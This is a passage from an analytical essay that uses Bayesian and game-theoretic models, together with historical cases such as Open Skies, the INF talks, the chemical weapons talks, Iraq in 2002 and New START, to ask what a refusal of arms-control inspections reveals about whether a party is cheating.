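| An inspection that reveals only whether there is a weapon | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| A result that stays confidential from a feared rival | Refuses | Still worries about what inspectors see | May accept, if it trusts the accuser and the promise |
| A credible guarantee against attack | Still refuses if it wants the weapon for its own sake | May accept if it feared that secrets would help an attacker | Has less reason to refuse |

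The third row draws on Bond and Zeng's finding that companies disclose less when rules require disclosure to be entirely public. The fourth is consistent with Benson and Wen's conclusion that security assurances can remove a normal party's motive for arming. Neither sign is conclusive, since a state may reject a guarantee because it does not believe it.

Even a clear sign that a party relies on doubt to deter attack does not show whether it is armed, because armed and unarmed parties both refuse to disclose in the full ambiguity equilibrium.

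Iran's recent hints about nuclear weapons suit a state that wants to keep its enemies uncertain, although they could also be bargaining threats. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* recounts an October 2025 interview in which Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that with hindsight he would have supported building a bomb in the 1990s. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reports that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90% while inspectors remain locked out. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes Iran's nuclear doctrine as moving from calculated latency, or keeping the option of a bomb open, to calculated ambiguity.

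But *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in late November 2026 that the suspension of inspections was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy. Eslami said Iran had no problem readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, but that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks on them. A condemnation would not make those sites harder to bomb, so if the IAEA issued one and Iran still refused, the stated reason would become much less credible.

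## Demands made in order to be refused

In the models so far, the accuser makes a fixed demand and only the inspected party has a choice. In practice, the accuser also chooses what to demand. If it wants information, it should ask for access that compliant parties can safely give. If it wants a pretext for attack or a propaganda victory, it may do better with terms that almost any state would reject. *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns against assuming that arms control is purely cooperative, since states often use negotiations to pursue competitive aims.

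### A modest demand and an extreme one

Suppose that 20% of parties are violators and that the accuser can make either of two demands.

| | Modest demand | Extreme demand |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that refuse | 90% | 100% |
| Compliant parties that refuse | 10% | 90% |
| All parties that refuse | 26% | 92% |
| Probability of violation after a refusal | 69% | 22% |
| Probability of violation after agreement | 3% | 0% |

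Out of 100 parties, 92 refuse the extreme demand, and 72 of those are compliant. The accuser therefore learns almost nothing from a refusal.

But the accuser may care more about what an audience believes, such as its own voters, its allies or the members of the UN Security Council. If the audience interprets a refusal of the extreme demand as it would a refusal of the modest one, it will put the probability of violation at 69% when the correct figure is 22%. Suppose the audience supports punishment whenever its estimate is at least 50%. It will then support punishment 26% of the time if the accuser makes the modest demand and 92% of the time if the accuser makes the extreme one.

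The accuser could not mislead an audience that knew both refusal rates, but it could still choose its terms to suit itself. Suppose every violator refuses and the accuser can set the share of compliant parties that refuse, $r$, by making its terms harsher or milder. The audience supports punishment if

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,r} \ge 0.5$$

which means that $r$ can be no more than 25%. At that level 40% of parties refuse, half of them compliant, and the audience supports punishing them all. If the terms are any harsher, it supports punishing none. An accuser in search of a pretext would therefore ask a well-informed audience to judge a fairly demanding request, and save the extreme one for an audience that pays little attention to the terms. Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed a similar choice in 2011, in which a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge who knows its design.

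### What restrains the accuser

The other side may say yes. Let $G$ be what the accuser gains from a refusal, $L$ what it loses if the party accepts, and $a$ the probability of acceptance. A demand made only for the sake of a refusal is worthwhile if

$$(1-a)\,G > a\,L$$

If the accuser expects acceptance 8% of the time, as with the extreme demand above, it can tolerate a loss from acceptance of up to 11.5 times the gain from refusal. At 50%, the loss must be smaller than the gain. So a bluff that is safe against one government can become dangerous when a more accommodating leader takes over.

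Audiences may also learn to examine the terms of a demand, especially if they see states they trust reject similar terms. This does little to restrain an accuser that makes its demand of only one state, because nobody then sees how a compliant state would have answered.

The accuser may have to accept the same terms itself, which raises $L$. This works less well if terms that look equal affect the two sides differently, and not at all if the accuser can impose them on one side only.

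### Joker clauses and Open Skies

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that American and Soviet disarmament plans routinely contained a "joker", a clause the other side could not accept. The rest of the plan would appeal to the public, so the side that rejected it would seem to oppose disarmament altogether.

Spanier and Nogee had in mind, among other plans, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. He insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators, although the Soviet Union relied on its veto to protect it from a Western majority. An article in The New York Review of Books concludes that Baruch's "draftsmanship ensured a Russian Nyet". The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) sees every sign that American officials were serious about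 the plan on which Baruch's was based. Both judgements can be right, because one person can write a sincere plan and another can add a clause that makes it unacceptable. The clause could even have been sincere, since a ban that any great power could violate with impunity would have been worth little. Using Spanier and Nogee's method, it is hard to tell a joker, a clause included to provoke refusal, from a requirement that its author considered essential, because both end in refusal.

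President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal is a better documented case. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, so that each could see that the other was not preparing for war. The Soviet government definitively rejected the idea on 4 August, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA.

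In an interview after leaving office, Eisenhower said he had been sure the Soviets would refuse. That is good evidence that he expected a refusal, but not that he would have withdrawn the offer if they had accepted. The Americans would have learned far more from flying over a closed country than the Soviets would have from flying over an open one, so the United States stood to gain from either answer. It was also developing the U-2 spy plane, which began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in 1956.

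The American response to an earlier Soviet concession is more suspicious. On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted much of a Western disarmament plan, including limits on the size of armed forces, and proposed inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields. In September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all the positions the United States had held before Geneva. American officials could correctly argue that nobody knew how to find hidden nuclear weapons, but the United States had still set aside its own terms soon after the Soviet Union moved towards them.

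The Soviet refusal of Open Skies was poor evidence of cheating, partly because there was no treaty to violate. U-2 photographs later showed that the Soviet bomber force was much smaller than many Americans had feared, so the Soviet Union, like Britain between the wars, had weakness to hide.

### Three inspections or seven

Two sides can be far apart in their demands without either one bluffing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

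An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference mattered. Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance that three inspections reach at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Seven inspections would have deterred a series of tests much more strongly, but they would probably have missed a single test. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and President Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

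Neither government seems to have made its demands in order to be refused. The Americans had come down from about 20 inspections a year. Khrushchev had withdrawn an offer of inspections and then renewed it, apparently believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two or three would be enough. Dean denied this. The two governments may have failed to agree because of misunderstanding and domestic pressure.

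Some American opponents of a test ban wanted the talks to fail, and they had a real technical problem to exploit. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, explains that opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard such a cavity would be to build and conceal. Daley expects similar disputes over limits on the computing power used to train AI models, and warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". O'Neill warned of the same tactic in calls for unambiguous verification.

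### An open invitation to inspect chemical weapons

On 18 April 1984, Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Under what Bush called an "open invitation", each state would have to open all its military and government-owned or government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. Bush acknowledged that such openness "would come at a price" for every state, including the United States, and insisted that the offer was sincere (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting*, 1984).

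The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, rejected the draft the following week. He called its verification provisions "deliberately unacceptable" and said they served to hide preparations for a $10 billion programme of new American chemical weapons, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984).

*US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, a secret directive President Reagan issued on 2 April, supports part of each side's account. It justified "anywhere-anytime" inspections by the need to detect and deter violations, and because it was secret, it was not written to impress the public. Reagan also ordered officials to find ways to protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons, which would have been pointless if everyone had been certain the inspections would be refused. But the directive also called for a publicity campaign to win support for both the treaty and the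 new weapons.

The terms were less equal than they looked, because an obligation to open government facilities would have exposed far more of the Soviet economy than of the American one. The Soviet state owned its country's industry, while private companies owned most American chemical plants.

The Soviet refusal gave supporters of the new weapons an argument. In *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, complained that Bush's proposal had received no serious response and argued that American restraint had failed.

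In August 1987, Moscow changed its position and accepted short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) alleges that some American officials had championed such inspections "in full confidence that they would be refused by the Soviets", but it does not name the officials or quote any of their documents. American military and intelligence agencies were now debating the inspections intensely. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposes the treaty that followed, the Bush administration dropped the demand for inspections at any time and in any place.

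### When Moscow threatened to say yes

Something similar happened in the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had refused inspections at any time and place in the early 1980s. On 12 March 1987, American negotiators proposed a package that included short-notice inspections of any suspected missile site. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* said that the Soviets could in principle ask to see the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but that the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's.

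Four days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) described the Soviets as "threatening to say yes". Secretary of State George Shultz said it was easy to talk about verification, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter."

Sources differ on how fully the Soviets accepted the proposal. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, says that they accepted it, to the Americans' surprise, and were willing to go further. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an official American history, shows that the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April omitted inspections of suspect sites but was in other respects more intrusive than the American draft, covering private factories and American bases in other countries. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev,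 seems to have promised openness before his negotiators put it in writing.

In late August, the Americans scaled back their demands. Officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles entirely instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads. Cheating is easier to spot when there should be no missiles at all. That was a good reason, but according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the government also weighed the risk of admitting Soviet inspectors to sensitive facilities and private property, because inspections would be reciprocal.

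The retreat and the fear of reciprocal inspections are therefore documented, but the claim that the demand was a trick is not. Time reported in 1987 that "some hard-liners," whom it did not name, had seen the demand as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement, and that the FBI and CIA resisted it because the Soviets might accept. A Pentagon verification expert told the Los Angeles Times that the government was not afraid the Soviets would accept and that inspections would do the United States more good than harm.

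Carelessness may explain such demands as much as cunning does. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, told Time that "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be". An accuser that is sure of a refusal has little reason to work out how acceptance would affect it, even if it would prefer an agreement.

A state can also bluff by accepting a demand. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalls that the Soviets tried to score propaganda points by taking positions more open than the American ones. He doubted that they would have carried all of them out. By then each side could gain by asking for more than it expected the other to grant.

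### An ultimatum for Iraq

The clearest written evidence of officials planning for a refusal is in British government papers from July 2002, which the *Sunday Times* published in 2005. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and British ministers needed a legal basis for joining in. A Cabinet Office paper for a meeting on 23 July said it was just possible that "an ultimatum could be cast in terms which Saddam would reject" but that other governments would not think unreasonable.

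According to the minutes of the meeting, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called the case for war thin and proposed an ultimatum to readmit UN inspectors, which he said would help with the legal justification for using force. The prime minister, Tony Blair, said that an Iraqi refusal would make a big difference politically and legally.

These officials were looking for terms much like those in the example of the well-informed audience, harsh enough that Iraq would refuse them but mild enough that other governments would blame Iraq for refusing. The papers prove that the officials saw a use for a refusal, but not that every minister hoped for one. A minister could have wanted inspectors to return while planning for the possibility that they would not.

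The ultimatum to Iraq did not have to apply to Britain or the United States, so only the need to persuade other governments restrained what they demanded. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and the invasion went ahead the following March.

### Why an honest accuser may ask for a great deal

A demand can be too weak as well as too strong. Suppose again that 20% of parties are violators, but most of them keep their weapons at secret sites. The accuser can ask to see either declared sites only or any site it suspects. The refusal rates are invented.

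| | Declared sites only | Any suspected site |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that refuse | 20% | 90% |
| Compliant parties that refuse | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of violation after a refusal | 33% | 36% |
| Probability of violation after agreement | 18% | 4% |

A refusal means about the same in both cases. The broader demand is useful when a party agrees to it, because most violators cannot risk agreeing. An honest accuser may therefore accept many refusals from innocent parties in return for an agreement it can trust, but an accuser that wants a pretext has no use for the agreement.

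Bush argued in 1984 that plants that produce chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from ordinary chemical plants, and that inspectors who visited only declared sites could not rule out hidden stocks. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* later conceded, similarly, that inspections under the missile treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missile, and contrasted them with inspections at any time and in any place. The United States had accepted a real loss of assurance by giving up its demand for these broader inspections.

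Honest negotiators can also drift into extreme demands. Glitman describes a cycle in which the American team imagined a way to cheat, devised an inspection to prevent it, and then imagined another. A White House official, Colonel Bob Linhard, called the result the "Fruit Loops problem", because under the American proposal the Soviets could have demanded access to a breakfast cereal factory. This happened because the team had no rule for deciding when its inspections were good enough, not because anyone had set out to write terms that the Soviets would refuse.

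### Questions for a third party

A third party can rarely read the accuser's secret papers at the time, but it can ask whether a more modest demand would have detected almost as much. In the first example, replacing the extreme demand with the modest one lowers the number of violators that refuse from 20 to 18 and the number of compliant parties that refuse from 72 to 8. An accuser that insists on the extreme demand should have to explain why making two more violators refuse is worth losing a clear answer from 64 compliant parties.

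By this test, the American demand for seven inspections in 1963 was defensible, because three would have caught noticeably fewer tests. The demand for access to any suspect missile site was also defensible while each side was to keep 100 warheads, but much less so once both agreed to keep none. In the chemical weapons talks, negotiators eventually found a demand that was easier to accept. Under the 1993 treaty, an inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it may cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

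A third party can also ask whether the accuser seriously considered a counter-offer. In the autumn of 1987, the Soviets admitted that part of a permitted missile closely resembled part of a banned one. They revived an American idea and proposed that American inspectors permanently monitor the Votkinsk factory that assembled the permitted missile. The Americans agreed, and opened a plant in Utah to Soviet inspectors in return. In 1955, by contrast, the Americans withdrew from their earlier positions when the Soviets moved closer to those positions. An accuser that really wants information can go further and offer several levels of access from the start.

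A violator can also make counter-offers, either to gain time or to steer inspectors away from what it is hiding. The third party therefore needs to check who would choose the inspection sites. Three inspections at sites the accuser picks may be a more serious offer than thirty at sites the inspected party has prepared.

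## Whether repeated refusals add evidence

An accuser that meets a refusal usually asks again. A third refusal looks worse than a first, and sometimes it is. In the first worked example, the prior probability of a violation was 20%, violators refused 90% of the time and compliant parties 30%, so one refusal raised the probability to 43%. If every party decides afresh each time, the likelihood ratio of 3 applies to each refusal, and three refusals give odds of

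$$0.25 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 6.75$$

or a probability of about 87%.

Now suppose that each party's reason for refusing is permanent. The compliant parties that refuse the first demand have a secret to protect, and they still have it at the second and third demands. Out of 100 parties, the same 18 violators and 24 compliant parties refuse every time, so the probability that a refusing party is a violator stays at 43% however many times it refuses.

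Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that 90% of violators and 20% of compliant parties always refuse, and that each remaining compliant party has a one in eight chance of refusing any given demand. The first refusal again raises the probability of a violation to 43%. The second raises it to 51% and the third to about 53%, where it levels off. By then the accuser has ruled out almost every party that refused for a temporary reason, leaving 18 violators and 16 compliant parties that will always refuse.

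### When a second refusal is new evidence

Refusals are independent if compliant parties that refused one demand are no more likely than other compliant parties to refuse the next, and if the same is true among violators. An accuser can get closer to independence by asking for something that the earlier excuse does not cover. For example, a state may keep inspectors out of a missile base because they would learn how to attack it. The same excuse covers a second missile base, so a refusal there adds little evidence, but it does not cover a civilian factory's import records. A compliant state that refuses access to both the base and the records needs two separate reasons, and fewer compliant states have two than have one.

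A change in political conditions can have the same effect. If a state refuses inspectors during a war and refuses them again two years after the peace, the war no longer explains the refusal. But the change has to remove the original reason for refusing. A new government that inherits the same army and secrets may refuse on the same grounds.

Accusers often raise the penalty between demands, which makes a later refusal more informative but not independent of the earlier ones. Suppose that 30% of compliant parties refuse at the first penalty, 20% at a heavier one and 10% at the heaviest, while 90% of violators refuse throughout. The compliant parties that refuse at the heaviest penalty also refused the first two demands, so only the last refusal counts. Its likelihood ratio is 9, which raises a 20% prior probability of violation to 69%. Multiplying the three ratios together would give 97%,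 because it would count the same compliant parties three times.

Research on companies suggests that disclosure decisions are seldom independent. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* studies managers' decisions to issue earnings forecasts and attributes 70.3% of the correlation between a company's decisions over time to the influence of past decisions on later ones. Similarly, a state that has refused once may refuse again because it has already taken a public position.

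A party may also refuse a first request to avoid setting a precedent. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, show that a company that discloses voluntarily implicitly commits to keep doing so, which makes it less willing to start. They expect the effect to be larger for companies with a long history of silence. By that reasoning, a tenth consecutive refusal may be weaker evidence than a first refusal from a party with no history.

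### Rationed inspections

The inspection game described earlier is played only once. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as earth tremors under a nuclear test ban or weapons leaving an assembly line. The inspected party can count the inspections, so it knows how many remain.

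Suppose $n$ periods and $m$ inspections are left, and the party intends a single violation. The inspector gains 1 by catching it and loses 1 by missing it. Let $v(n,m)$ be the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. The table gives the inspector's payoffs in the first of the remaining periods.

| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | $v(n-1,\,m-1)$ | 1 |
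| Inspector waits | $v(n-1,\,m)$ | −1 |

As in the one-shot game, each side acts at random, which gives the recursion

$$v(n,m) = \frac{v(n-1,m) + v(n-1,m-1)}{2 + v(n-1,m) - v(n-1,m-1)}$$

An inspector with no inspections left loses 1, so $v(n,0) = -1$. An inspector who can visit in every remaining period deters the party completely, so $v(n,m) = 0$ when $m$ is at least $n$.

Take two periods and one inspection. If the inspector uses the visit at once and finds nothing, the party can safely violate in the second period, which is worth −1 to the inspector. If the inspector waits and the party has complied, the party will also comply in the second period, which is worth 0. So

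$$v(2,1) = \frac{0 - 1}{2 + 0 + 1} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

In the first period, the inspector visits with probability one third, and the party violates with probability one third. Over both periods, the party violates with probability five ninths and escapes detection in four out of five of those cases. With a third period and only one inspection, the inspector's expected loss rises to one half.

In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) extends the game to several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that together yield enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each theft is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many earlier thefts succeeded. This is useful because an inspector who was absent would not know whether a theft had occurred. Von Stengel also shows that an inspector does better by committing to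 a random schedule in advance, because the inspected party then complies as long as any inspections remain.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys such models in arms control, auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. But in the one-shot game, Dresher's game and von Stengel's extension of it, the inspected party cannot refuse an inspection.

Adding a right to refuse would not help much. A compliant party in these games loses nothing by being inspected, so only a party in the middle of a violation would refuse. If a refusal ended the game and carried half the penalty of being caught, the party's expected gain in the two-period case would rise from 0.33 to 0.4. The first refusal would prove a violation, and there would never be a second to interpret. A series of refusals would need interpreting only if compliant parties sometimes had a reason to refuse too.

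### Refusing for the sake of a reputation

One such reason is that today's answer affects tomorrow's demands. Economists studied this with a model of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. A price war against any one competitor costs the store more than sharing the market, but might frighten off the others. The game theorist Reinhard Selten pointed out that this reasoning fails if everyone knows the store's payoffs. The store will not fight the last competitor, because nobody is left to frighten. The last competitor therefore enters regardless of what happened before, so fighting the second-last one is pointless too, and so on back to the first.

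Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restored the intuition by adding a small chance that the store prefers to fight. In arms control terms, suppose 10% of parties are stubborn and would rather refuse any demand than give in. The rest are pliable and would open up if only one demand were at stake. An accuser gains 0.5 if the party opens up and loses 0.5 if it refuses. The table applies Kreps and Wilson's formulas to a party that receives a demand at each stage and refuses every one.

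| Demands left, including this one | Pliable parties that refuse | Probability that the party is stubborn, before refusal | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 78% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

When many demands lie ahead, a flexible party refuses as readily as a stubborn one to protect its reputation for stubbornness, so early refusals reveal nothing, however many there are. A refusal becomes informative only near the end, when the reputation has little further use. Giving in once destroys the reputation, because a stubborn party would never give in. A party that is complying with the agreement may therefore refuse a harmless inspection to maintain a reputation for guarding its secrets.

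The accuser learns here whether the party is stubborn. If stubbornness is as common among compliant parties as among violators, even the last refusal in the table does not change the probability of a violation.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar results by assuming that competitors suspect the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. They find that a reputation is worth more when its owner expects to use it often and cares more about the future. So a state that expects decades of demands from several rivals has a better excuse for an early refusal than one facing a single inspection under a treaty about to expire.

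A chain store can deter competitors because they would lose money in a price war. The comparison doesn't extend to an accuser that wants a refusal as a pretext, because such an accuser loses nothing by asking again, so a party gains nothing by looking stubborn. Kreps and Wilson also consider a rival with its own reputation to protect. In that case, both sides may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first. A long exchange of demands and refusals can be a contest of this sort.

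Violators can cooperate early to build a reputation for compliance. Suppose that the prior probability of a violation is 20%, that 70% of compliant parties always admit inspectors, and that half of violators do the same while their work is at an early stage or hidden elsewhere. Repeated agreement to inspections then cannot lower the probability of a violation below about 15%. Only clean findings at places where a violation would show can lower it further.

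### What the timing reveals

Even when refusals reveal nothing about guilt, an accuser can reasonably grow more worried as they continue, because the results of the last inspection become out of date. If a party was clean at that inspection and has a 5% chance each year of starting to violate, the probability of a violation reaches 14% after three years without inspections and 23% after five.

Continued silence can also increase suspicion. In *Disclosing a Random Walk*, Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2024) model a company whose value changes constantly and whose manager only sometimes has current evidence of it. The share price falls between disclosures because investors increasingly suspect that the manager is hiding something. Managers therefore sometimes publish mildly bad news to stop the suspicion from growing. Similarly, a state that has committed a minor breach may do better to admit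 it than to let its accuser suspect a major one.

The date on the evidence also matters. In a model by Kolb and Zhou (2026), *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a party's condition switches between good and bad, and at some random moment the party obtains one piece of proof of its condition at that time. If the proof is dated, a party with good news discloses it immediately, since waiting only prolongs the suspicion. A party with bad news waits until the news is old enough to do no harm. Suppose that parties are in good condition 80% of the time in the long run and that the two switching rates add up to 0.5 a year. After proof of bad condition that is $t$ years old, the probability that the party is now in good condition is

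$$0.8\,(1 - e^{-0.5t})$$

If the accuser puts that probability at 50% for a silent party, the party gains by disclosing once its bad news is about two years old.

When proof is undated, a party with good news may hold it back to present later as fresh, so delay is weaker evidence of bad news. Kolb and Zhou conclude that requiring timestamps can lead parties to disclose information sooner. In arms control, this is a reason to ask for dated logs or sealed camera recordings rather than documents that could come from any year.

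Delay can even count in a party's favour. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Not Only What But also When*, consider a manager who may learn up to two facts about a company over two periods. If the manager has disclosed only one by the end, investors value the company at least as highly when that disclosure came late as when it came early. They reason that a manager who had known the other fact early, and found it middling, would have published it then. Ruling out that case makes it more likely that the manager does not know the other fact. This works only because investors cannot tell when the manager learned each fact. A state that owns a building could have opened it from the start, so it gets no such benefit from waiting.

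Outside news also affects the timing of disclosure. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, show that bad news about the market can prompt companies to release their own information immediately, while good news slows them down. A state might similarly open a site soon after a damaging leak. Opening it quickly would suggest that the site looks better than the leak implied, but not that it looks innocent.

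### Refusal after years of openness

If refusals and agreements were independent, a party in the opening example that agreed once and refused once would have a 10% probability of violation, half the prior. Most people would still find the refusal alarming, with some reason. A party that has long admitted inspectors has shown that ordinary inspections do it little harm, so a permanent excuse for refusing is no longer plausible, and a refusal means that either conditions or the party itself has changed.

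Suppose the accuser puts the probability of a violation at 8% after years of clean inspections. If only 5% of compliant parties with such a record would suddenly refuse, compared with 90% of violators, a refusal raises the probability to 61%. If a war has begun and half of compliant parties would now refuse, a refusal raises the probability only to 14%.

Russia's conduct under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is closer to the second case. The two governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia then declined to resume them, complaining about unequal access, and in January 2023 the United States reported that it could not certify Russian compliance, according to the Arms Control Association. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. The association's *New START on the Brink*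 recounts that President Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine, but later said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits.

The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research organisation, attributes the decision to Russia's duty to report the locations of its heavy bombers while Ukraine was attacking Russian airbases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. This is a Russian account of Russian motives, but the danger it describes began with the war and would have existed even if Russia was not cheating.

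The two sides had exchanged five or six notifications a day under the treaty, so thousands went unsent before it expired in February 2026. These don't amount to thousands of separate refusals, because they followed from a single decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors. Once one side has refused, a compliant state may refuse too, in retaliation.

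The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) was required either to certify that Russia was complying or to detail its noncompliance. Blocking inspections was itself noncompliance, so Russia was noncompliant whatever it did with its warheads. Successive American reports found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Three years of refusal turned out to be poor evidence of a large build-up, though without inspections nobody could determine whether there had been a small one.

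### Refusing one site, or opening it late

A party that refuses only one site can look worse than one that refuses them all, because general excuses, such as national pride or fear of setting a precedent, apply to every site. A party that opens nine sites and closes the tenth can no longer use those excuses. The table keeps the 20% prior and the overall refusal rates of 90% and 30%, but divides the refusals using two invented splits.

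| | Violators | Compliant parties | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No site is known to be sensitive: refuse one site | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| No site is known to be sensitive: refuse every site | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| One site is known to be sensitive: refuse only that site | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| One site is known to be sensitive: refuse every site | 40% | 5% | 67% |

Refusing access to only one site is more suspicious than refusing access to every site if that site has no obvious legitimate secret. But if it is known to house a missile laboratory, for example, refusing access to it alone looks like ordinary caution, and a blanket refusal needs explaining.

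Delay followed by access is harder to interpret, because the party did eventually cooperate. Suppose violators are three times as likely as compliant parties to stall before letting inspectors in. The delay then raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 43%. If violators use the time to remove evidence, so that inspectors find only one violation in five, a clean report lowers the probability only to 38%, which is still above the original 20%. If they could not have removed anything and inspectors would still find four violations in five, the same report lowers it to 13%.

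The accuser therefore needs to know how long a clean-up takes. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, distinguish inspectors who aim to detect a violation as early as possible from those who must detect it within a critical time. If evidence can disappear in an afternoon, a one-day delay may be as damaging as a refusal. A week's delay may matter little at a store of heavy fuel casks if cameras and seals would show that someone had moved them.

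## Offering several levels of access

An accuser learns little by asking the same question again if the party's reason for refusing is permanent. It can learn more by offering a choice. In what economists call screening, the side that lacks information offers a menu whose options appeal to different types of party, so that each party's choice reveals its type. For example, an insurer may offer one policy with a low premium and a high deductible and another with the reverse. Careful drivers tend to pick the first because they expect few accidents.

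If an accuser offers only full access, a compliant party with many military secrets may refuse, as violators do. If the accuser adds an option that protects those secrets, the party can accept it. Once every compliant party can accept at least one option, refusing them all becomes strong evidence of a violation again.

### A menu with two kinds of inspection

Suppose the accuser offers full access or filtered access, which shows inspectors less. Inspectors catch 95% of violators under full access and 60% under filtered access, and a violator loses 100 if caught. Under full access, a compliant party loses 10 if it has few secrets and 60 if it has many. Under filtered access, these losses fall to 5 and 15, but any party that picks this option must also accept extra routine checks, which add 20 to its loss. Violators have no secrets apart from the violation. A party that refuses both options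 loses $R$ as a penalty. The table gives each type's expected loss.

| | Full access | Filtered access | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, few secrets | 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 | $R$ |
| Compliant, many secrets | 60 | 15 + 20 = 35 | $R$ |
| Violator | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.60 × 100 + 20 = 80 | $R$ |

If $R$ is between 35 and 80, compliant parties with few secrets choose full access, those with many choose filtered access, and only violators refuse. A refusal then proves a violation, however much the accuser trusted the party beforehand.

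The next table shows the results of other values of $R$ for 100 parties: 20 violators, 40 compliant parties with few secrets and 40 compliant parties with many.

| Penalty for refusing | Who refuses | Probability of violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Everyone | 20% |
| 10 to 35 | Violators and parties with many secrets | 33% |
| 35 to 80 | Violators | 100% |
| Above 80 | Nobody | No refusals to interpret |

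Above 80, the violators move to filtered access. Inspectors catch 12 of them, and the other 8 get clean reports, along with 40 compliant parties. A party with a clean report from filtered access therefore still has a 17% probability of being a violator, only slightly below the original 20%.

Raising the penalty for refusal, $R$, from 79 to 81 increases a violator's expected loss only from 79 to 80, and raising it further has no effect because violators no longer refuse. But the accuser, who identified all 20 violators when $R$ was 79, misses 8 of them when it is 81. Too harsh a penalty for refusal can hide violators, as it did in the simplified version of Helfstein's argument.

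### Whether the menu is worth offering

Either kind of inspection alone could also separate violators from compliant parties. The last column of this table measures deterrence as how much more a party loses by violating than by complying when $R$ is at the top of its range.

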